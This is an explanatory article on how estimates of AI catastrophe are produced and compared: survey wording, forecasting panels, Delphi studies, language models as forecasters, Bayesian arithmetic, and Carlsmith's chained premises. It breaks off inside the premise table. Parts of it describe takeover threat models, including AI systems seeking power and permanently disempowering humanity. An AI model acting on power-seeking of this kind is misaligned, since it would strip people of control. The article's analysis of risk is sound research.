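# How probabilities of advanced AI outcomes are elicited, chained and combined, and how far they depend on priors

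## What does it mean to put a probability on an AI outcome?

A probability of an AI outcome is a number, usually a percentage, that expresses how likely someone thinks it is that advanced AI will arrive by some date, develop at some speed or do some particular harm. Researchers, company executives and forecasting panels all give such numbers. The best known is the probability that AI causes human extinction or something close to it, which people in the field call "p(doom)". Nearly all of these numbers come from judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Someone thinks about the question, perhaps breaks it into parts or asks other people, and settles on one probability, the headline figure.

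In September 2026 such figures reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend), replied on 9 September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

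Others give higher estimates. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of such systems, give a figure above 90% in MIRI's *The Problem*.

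Forecasting panels give far lower probabilities. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. The median expert gave a probability of 2% by 2050, which the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports alongside the executives' warnings. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers under the assumption that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030.

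| Who | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | none |
| Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none |
| Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none | none |
| MIRI | above 90% | human extinction | none | no aggressive policy response in the near term |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2% | more than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2050 | none |
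| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 10% | the same | 2100 | rapid AI progress by 2030 |

### Outcome, deadline and condition

Almost every row of the table concerns a different event, and the first difference is the outcome. Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any comparably permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual example is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but AI systems, or a few people who command them, hold power that everyone else can never win back. The institute asked its panel about a global catastrophe, which it defines as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, or over 800 million people at today's population.

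If AI systems permanently took control without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet the panel's definition. A plague that AI helped design, which killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild, would meet the panel's definition but might not be existential. So a person's probability for one of these outcomes doesn't limit how high their probability for the other can be. But extinction is one way for an existential catastrophe to happen, so it can't be more probable than existential catastrophe.

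Speakers switch between definitions, sometimes within a sentence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", in a post that International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI separated the two, writing that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but saw a number of ways for AI to go poorly for humanity (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post). Paul Christiano, a longstanding safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control and gave no number, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Journalists and forecasters also change the definitions when they report other people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute presents the much-repeated 25% figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's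 chief executive, as a chance of human extinction, while International Business Times presents it as the top of a 10–25% range for "civilizational catastrophe".

A single author's p(doom) depends on which outcomes it counts. *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book that predicts near-certain extinction, counts only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and puts the probability at 2.6%. It gives about 8% to AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two don't overlap, counting both as doom would give a p(doom) of between 10 and 11% from the same beliefs.

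Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts who gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by that date with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A different panel rated 18 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* defines catastrophic as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A large enough financial loss would qualify even if nobody died, so the panel's estimates are not equivalent to Hubinger's warning with an earlier date.

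The probability also depends on the deadline. It can only grow as the date moves out, because something that has not happened by 2030 may still happen by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also puts its catastrophe question to four leading AI models and takes the median of their answers. In September 2026 that median was 0.01% for the next twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is 26 times the 2030 figure, although the forecasters, the event and the evidence are the same. A small slip in the date therefore matters. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts ten years to about four. Irving sets no date for the deaths. His "two to 10 years" is the period in which he thinks people's actions will determine the outcome.

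Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found many expert forecasters too vague to be held to account, and that his remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. AI forecasts also need a stated condition. MIRI's number applies to a world without an aggressive policy response, and MIRI could hold a much lower number for the world it actually expects. Amodei now declines to give a single number, largely for this reason. He told CNN in September 2026 that the chance of disaster is very low if the industry takes the right paths and could be higher than the quoted figures if it takes the wrong one, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper*. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes his explanation that his earlier "unconditional probabilities" were just an easy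 way to express that there is some chance of things going wrong.

But differences in wording don't explain all the disagreement. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, so Hubinger must give the panel's event more than 10% as well. The median expert gave it 2%, which is lower by at least a factor of five, and asking the panel about Hubinger's narrower and earlier event could only lower its answer. In an earlier project, the organisers asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12% for this same outcome and deadline.

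### Credence and frequency

When an insurer says that a driver has a 4% chance of an accident this year, the number comes from counting past accidents. The insurer chooses a reference class, a set of comparable past cases such as drivers in the same city, and works out the base rate, which is how often accidents happened among them. Anyone with the records can repeat the count, but choosing the class takes judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% or so with the choice of data. For some events, a trusted theory helps to make up for missing cases. Asteroid impacts are the standard example, since they are purely physical events.

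Human extinction through AI has no such record, and there is no settled theory from which to calculate its probability. A probability for it is therefore a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim. The number still has a definite meaning, because somebody with a 10% credence in extinction by 2036 considers it as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of ten red and ninety white balls. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that Hubinger's 10% is a subjective credence built mostly from priors and judgement. That seems right as a description, and it applies equally to the sceptics' 0.12%.

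Two people with the same information can hold different credences without either making an arithmetic error, but the rules of probability require each person's credences to be consistent with one another. A person who gives 5% to existential catastrophe by 2100 cannot also give 8% to extinction by 2100, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. A credence does not have to be precise. Irving says he claims no precision for his 50% and uses it to convey how many basic debates about AI remain unresolved.

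### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. "P(B given A)" means the probability of B in a world where A holds. The chain rule connects it to the probability that both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Let A be "superintelligence arrives by 2036", where superintelligence means AI that is smarter than the most capable people, and let B be "AI kills all humans by 2036". International Business Times reports that Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. On that view B more or less requires A, so P(B) is close to P(A) × P(B given A). A P(B) of 10% could then be 20% × 50%, for someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely by 2036 but very deadly, or 80% × 12.5%, for someone who thinks it is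 likely by then but mostly survivable. These two people would want quite different evidence before changing their minds. Hubinger's post does not give such a split. Some sceptics question P(A). The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI's recent achievements do not show that it can sustain its own improvement without people.

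The second factor has to be conditional. P(B given A) is often much higher than P(B), and multiplying P(A) by P(B) is correct only when A doesn't change the probability of B. The rule extends to any number of steps, as long as each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps happened: P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and so on. A series of estimates multiplied in this way is called a chain.

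When B can happen with or without A, the two routes add up:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Conditional probabilities can be turned into an unconditional one by averaging them, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose someone accepts MIRI's 90% probability of extinction without an aggressive policy response, puts it at 10% with one, and thinks the two cases equally likely. (The 10% and the even odds are invented for the example.) The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as Irving's figure. So two people who agree entirely about AI could give 90% and 50%, if the first assumes no aggressive policy response and the second also estimates how likely one is. Amodei's two answers could be combined in the same way if he gave a probability that the industry will take the right path.

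### Odds and Bayes' rule

Odds are handier than percentages for tracking how evidence changes a credence. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 20% is 1 to 4, and 10% is 1 to 9.

The credence that someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account is their prior. How far the evidence should move them depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. By the chain rule, P(H and E) equals P(H) × P(E given H), and it also equals P(E) × P(H given E). The same holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first case by the second makes P(E) cancel, and what remains is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

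odds of H after the evidence = prior odds of H × likelihood ratio

In a town where it rains on 20% of nights, a resident who wakes up and hasn't yet looked outside has a prior of 20% that it rained, which is odds of 1 to 4. The resident then sees that the pavement is wet. It is wet after 90% of rainy nights and, because of street cleaning, after 15% of dry ones. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, gives new odds of 6 to 4, or a credence of 60%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 nights, 20 are rainy, and 18 of those leave the pavement wet. The other 80 are dry, and the pavement is wet after 12 of them. Rain therefore came before 18 of the 30 wet mornings, which is 60%.

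In a desert town where it rains on 2% of nights, the same wet pavement and the same ratio of 6 lead to a credence of only 11%. The residents of both towns have reasoned correctly, and they can defend their priors with weather records. People who estimate AI outcomes mostly have no such records. Their priors are often weakly held, meaning that they rest on so little evidence that their holders could easily have chosen others, or would soon give them up.

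Odds also show how far apart two people's forecasts are. The sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To move a sceptic to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

### The operations behind a headline figure

A few operations produce nearly all the published numbers. The simplest is to ask someone directly for a probability. A forecaster can also start from a base rate in some reference class and adjust it upwards for signs that this case is riskier than earlier ones, or downwards for bottlenecks, the obstacles that must be overcome before the outcome can happen. Another method is to split the outcome into a chain of steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the estimates. When several people have answered, someone must pool their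 probabilities into one, for instance by taking the median. Many figures involve more than one of these operations. An expert on a panel may have started from a base rate, adjusted it for two or three bottlenecks and written down a single percentage, which the organisers then pooled with everyone else's.

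## How are the estimates obtained, and how much does the wording matter?

The most direct way to get a probability is to ask people for one. The number they give depends on who is asked, how the outcome is described and what form the answer has to take. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

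### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who recently published at a fixed set of leading AI venues (two conferences at first, six venues since 2023), rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them, or roughly 15%, took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports. Excluding replies from people outside the intended group left the 1,580 in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

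About 85% of the people invited to the 2023 survey didn't reply, and those who did may be unusually worried about AI. AI Impacts took some precautions against this. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The most useful check is to look only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so committed worriers did not produce the 2023 median. This check can't show what the people who didn't reply would have said, and no one has published the same check for 2024, when fewer people replied.

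Other gaps in the sample may bias the estimates in either direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond in 2023, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of disaster. The companies that build the most advanced models publish less and less at the six venues, so the survey probably under-represents their staff.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

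The survey's main question about arrival is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge when this becomes possible, whether or not anyone then puts the machines to work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) how they turned the 2022 and 2023 answers into a date.

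The researchers asked a random half of the respondents in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half what the chance would be after fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Either way, each person provided three points on a curve that starts near zero and rises over time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

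In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who supplied years put the 50% point at 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it at 2057. The two forms of the question should give the same curve, because someone who thinks the chance reaches 50% in 2040 should also say 50% when asked about 2040. Both groups came from the same population of researchers and answered in the same month, using the same definition. The date reported in the news, 2047, is a blend of the two groups' answers. If AI Impacts had used only one form, it would have reported either 2040 or 2057.

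That 17-year gap is larger than the biggest change between consecutive rounds, when the date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The change over time is still informative, because both rounds used both forms in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. The survey is therefore better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates for advanced AI than of any particular year.

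### All tasks and all occupations

A smaller group of respondents was asked when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. But respondents gave very different dates for tasks and occupations. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds with those Portfolio reports for the fourth.

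| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Nobody knows what causes the gap. Grace and colleagues point to two differences in the set-up. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering, those asked about occupations had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all occupations. The phrase "every task" may also make people think of things they do at a computer.

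A writer can correctly cite the same survey to say that AI researchers expect human-level AI within two decades (2042) or around the end of the century (2098). A third estimate comes from a 2023 survey question about how much of the distance to human level each respondent's own field had covered during their career. Extending that rate of progress into the future gave a median projection of 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations.

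Questions about speed have the same problem. In one, respondents rated how likely it was that a particular argument was broadly correct. The argument was that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in 2023 was "even chance" (41–60%). In another question, respondents estimated the probability that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at everything, and the median was 20%. One person can hold both opinions, because two years is shorter than five, but the results could produce either the headline "researchers give an intelligence explosion a 50% chance" or "researchers give it 20%".

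### Extinction or disempowerment

The survey's most quoted number concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question comes in three versions, and each respondent sees one. The first asks for the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome. The second specifies that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it, and the third specifies that it happens within 100 years.

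The outcomes in the second and third versions are special cases of the outcome in the first, so a consistent person could not give either a higher probability. In 2023, though, the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about loss of control. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. A concrete cause may make the disaster easier to imagine.

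How people pick numbers probably matters too. All the medians that AI Impacts lists for its extinction questions from 2016 to 2023 are exactly 5% or 10%, which suggests that answers bunch at round numbers. A small change in opinion can then move the median from one round number to the next. In the December 2024 round, the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, to 18.3% from the 16.2% that Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives for the 2023 answers. According to Portfolio, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions in 2024 gave at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred had written 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. So researchers did become somewhat more worried, but the doubling of the median overstates the change.

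The mean is so much higher than the median because some respondents gave very high probabilities. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the probability at 25% or more. Neither number measures the chance of extinction alone, since the question also covers permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts suspects that many respondents had something other than extinction in mind, because some described other disasters in their written comments.

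A more basic doubt is whether people who write "5%" mean it. Someone who thinks a disaster is possible but very unlikely may pick a small whole-number percentage, when one in a million would express the belief better. In 2023 the organisers of a forecasting tournament reported an experiment that gives some support to this doubt. They told one group of respondents about other rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given under the usual wording.

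AI Impacts doubts that its respondents make this mistake. It argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, whereas many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, which can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher answers than the rest, although they must have come across other rare risks while doing so. These are good reasons to believe that an AI researcher who answers 10% doesn't mean one in a million. They give less support to the exact value, and it would be easy to test the effect of the wording by giving the "1 in X" version to a random subset of respondents in the next survey.

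Open questions give a different impression of researchers' concerns. Portfolio notes that in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the probability estimates, because a person can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

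### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), instead of a fresh sample, and asks it a new set of questions every few months. The institute questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

Some of the panel's questions refer to a public measurement, which leaves respondents little room to interpret them differently. In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update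 Their AI Timelines*.

The panel's catastrophe forecasts quoted earlier come from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, given each of two scenarios for the world in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The panel also gave unconditional forecasts.

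| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Assuming rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking for conditional forecasts separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous fast improvement would be, which a single number combines. The median expert thinks rapid progress over the next few years would make a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely as slow progress would. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective laws.

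The unconditional figure in the table should be a weighted average of the other two, so a reader can check the rows against one another. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and w were the probability of rapid progress, then 2% = w × 5% + (1 − w) × 1%, which makes w 25%. The same calculation gives 24% for the 2030 figures and 38% for the 2100 figures. The check is rough, because progress can also fall between slow and rapid, and because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

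In one question from the same wave, the word "initial" decided whether an event counted. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The institute did not count the order because Anthropic had already released both models.

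### When a forecast of votes is reported as a probability

In November 2025 the institute published the first results from LEAP. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance.

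The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey asked experts to predict how a future vote would split. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question: what percentage of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, will choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what has happened? The institute asked it this way because no instrument measures whether progress has been "rapid", and a vote by the panel would settle the matter in 2030. But the predicted share of votes is a different quantity from the probability of the event, as the commentator titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

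The share of a panel that an expert expects to vote for an outcome can differ widely from the probability the expert gives that outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that three experts each give 23% as the expected share of panellists who will vote "rapid". The first is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to vote "rapid" anyway, so this expert's probability of rapid progress is zero. The second gives rapid progress a 23% probability and thinks the result will be obvious to everyone. The third gives it 5%, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 19.5% to do so if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 19.5%, or about 23%. The published figure is therefore compatible with probabilities of 0%, 5% and 23%, and readers can't work out an expert's probability from it without knowing how that expert expected the panel to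 vote.

Panellists also have to choose the scenario that fits best, even if it fits badly. A vote for "rapid" in 2030 could mean only that AI has come closer to the rapid description than to the moderate one, and AI might still not have written a prizewinning novel.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed the text. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert predicts that 23% of panellists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors a rapid scenario matching some of the claims. The new wording is accurate but much harder to put in a headline. Because the 23% is a predicted share of panellists, it can't confirm the weight of about 25% that the ninth wave's catastrophe forecasts imply for rapid progress, even though the two numbers are close.

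### A lower bar for catastrophe

The highest figures from a large group of experts come from a Delphi study connected with the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In a Delphi study, panel members answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers from the previous round. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe over the next five years.

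NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the Delphi panel's highest estimates were 21.5% for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons. Concentration of power followed at 18%, an AI arms race at 16.6% and false information at 12.8%. The panel's top figure is about 70 times the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave AI-caused catastrophe by 2030.

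Most of that difference comes from the definition. The Delphi study set the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while LEAP set it at more than 800 million deaths. The financial threshold is particularly easy to reach. Victims of cybercrime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's experts expect $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. On that path, the losses reported to this one agency in one country would total more than $100 billion before 2030. Only part of this crime depends on AI, but a respondent who added up many small losses would think the threshold much easier to reach than one who pictured a single disaster.

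The financial threshold is also low relative to the death threshold. Pairing a million deaths with $100 billion implies $100,000 per death. When the Forecasting Research Institute needed equivalent thresholds for its automated forecasts of AI-related incidents, it paired 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to $2.2 trillion.

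The two panels come much closer together on LEAP's own question with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. The experts gave such an AI-driven event a 62% chance by 2050 and, assuming it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, which is in the same range as the Delphi estimates. The 70-fold gap becomes small without any change in the experts' views about AI. Some real disagreement remains, because 50 deaths is a far lower bar than a million and LEAP's 15% covers AI-driven events of every kind, whereas the Delphi panel gave 21.5% to one kind alone.

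The 24 Delphi figures can't be added up to give an overall risk because the dangers overlap. A single cyberattack by an AI system might count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and under the arms race that led a company to release the system too early. If all the figures come from the same experts, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the largest figure, 21.5%. How much higher it is depends on the amount of overlap, which can't be worked out from the separate estimates. Experiments on splitting outcomes into parts suggest that asking about two dozen dangers one at a time may also raise the individual answers.

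### Language models as respondents

Since 2026 forecasters have also put these questions to AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's four-model forecasts come from its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) dashboard, which uses the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. At its launch in September 2026 these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week, every model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The median weights all four models equally.

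The launch figures for an AI-caused catastrophe, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, are higher than the 0.3% and 2% that LEAP's experts gave to a similar question a few months earlier. The 2050 figure is the median of four models' estimates, which ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must have averaged 6%, and neither can have been below 4.5%. Three models therefore gave fairly similar answers and Opus 5 gave a much lower one. The median doesn't show this gap, although a plain average of the four would still be about 5%.

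The institute also asks how the forecasts change if AI improves faster than expected. Each model predicts the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then forecasts the probability of catastrophe assuming the score lands at the 75th percentile of that prediction. Under this assumption, the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42. The human experts' 2030 figure was more than 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but the gap between those two scenarios is far larger than six months of slightly better scores.

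The institute justifies taking such forecasts seriously by citing ForecastBench, its benchmark for predicting real events, on which an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. This result shows that AI models can rival people on ordinary questions about the near future, but it has limited bearing on AIRO. A benchmark can only score a forecast once the answer is known, so it can't yet score forecasts about 2050. None of the events ForecastBench can score involves AI killing a tenth of humanity, so a model could forecast elections and prices very well and still be wrong about the probability of such a catastrophe by a factor of ten.

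Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, used a simpler method on many more models. On 6 November 2026, he put the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey to them word for word, through a single online service and without web access. He asked each model five times and averaged its answers. The final sample contained 241 models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

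Kauk's 10% and AIRO's 6% are compatible because Kauk's question includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline, whereas AIRO's requires mass death by 2050. AIRO's figure for 2100 is above 10%.

The estimates from the 241 models had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers. Part of the models' agreement is an effect of the method, because averaging five answers removes some of the random variation that a human survey leaves in. Kauk's reliability figures suggest that single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the models would still agree far more than the researchers.

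But agreement among sources supports a claim only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and four witnesses each give testimony that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the witnesses are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by all four likelihood ratios, giving 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. If three of them merely repeat the first, the odds only double, and the probability rises to 18%.

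Language models are closer to the second case. They learned from largely the same text, including published surveys and essays about the probability of doom, and their developers then trained them in similar ways to give measured answers. In Kauk's study, 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and more models may have relied on them without mentioning it. At least half of the models came out before the latest AI Impacts round was published, so they can't all have copied its 10% median, but plenty of earlier writing about the risk contained similar numbers. AIRO's models can also look up what human panels have said, and all four come from two companies.

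Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective number of respondents. If n estimates have equally large errors, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, then the average of all n is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The 241 models would count as 241 if r were 0, but as about two if r were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. At r = 0.5, adding another thousand models would hardly change the count. Nobody can measure the real r for a question whose answer is unknown. Nobody can infer it from the narrow spread either, because models that share an error will agree with one another as closely as models that are all correct.

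Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as pure repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher probabilities. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the range that the models gave as plausible. The higher estimates from more capable models may reflect better analysis of the danger, or just better recall of what worried people have written.

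Kauk used one English prompt, so it is unknown how much the 10% would change with different wording. Tests on everyday questions give some reason to think it would change. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and a guess about it, then measured how far one new sentence moved their probability for the guess. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the sentence moved the probability 2 to 9 percentage points further when it began with "Here is something else you learned" than when it began with "Someone said that". The answer format also mattered, as models that had to list five weighted estimates gave extreme answers less often than models that had to give a single number.

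Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and then asking them the same question, to test how far the 10% figure just repeats those estimates. If the answers scattered or moved far from 10%, the present agreement would mostly reflect what people had already written.

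## How does a chain of conditional estimates produce one figure?

Surveys collect a respondent's final number but usually not the reasoning behind it. The best-known attempt to show the reasoning behind an AI risk figure comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits one route to catastrophe into six premises, assigns a credence to each and multiplies the credences. The product, about 5%, was his probability that by 2070 AI systems outside human control would permanently take power from humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

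The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world good enough to predict what the system would gain from more power over people. It doesn't have to be superintelligent. The worry is that a system with the wrong objectives may seek power that nobody meant it to have, because power helps with almost any objective.

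### The six premises

| Premise (all by 2070) | Credence, assuming the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
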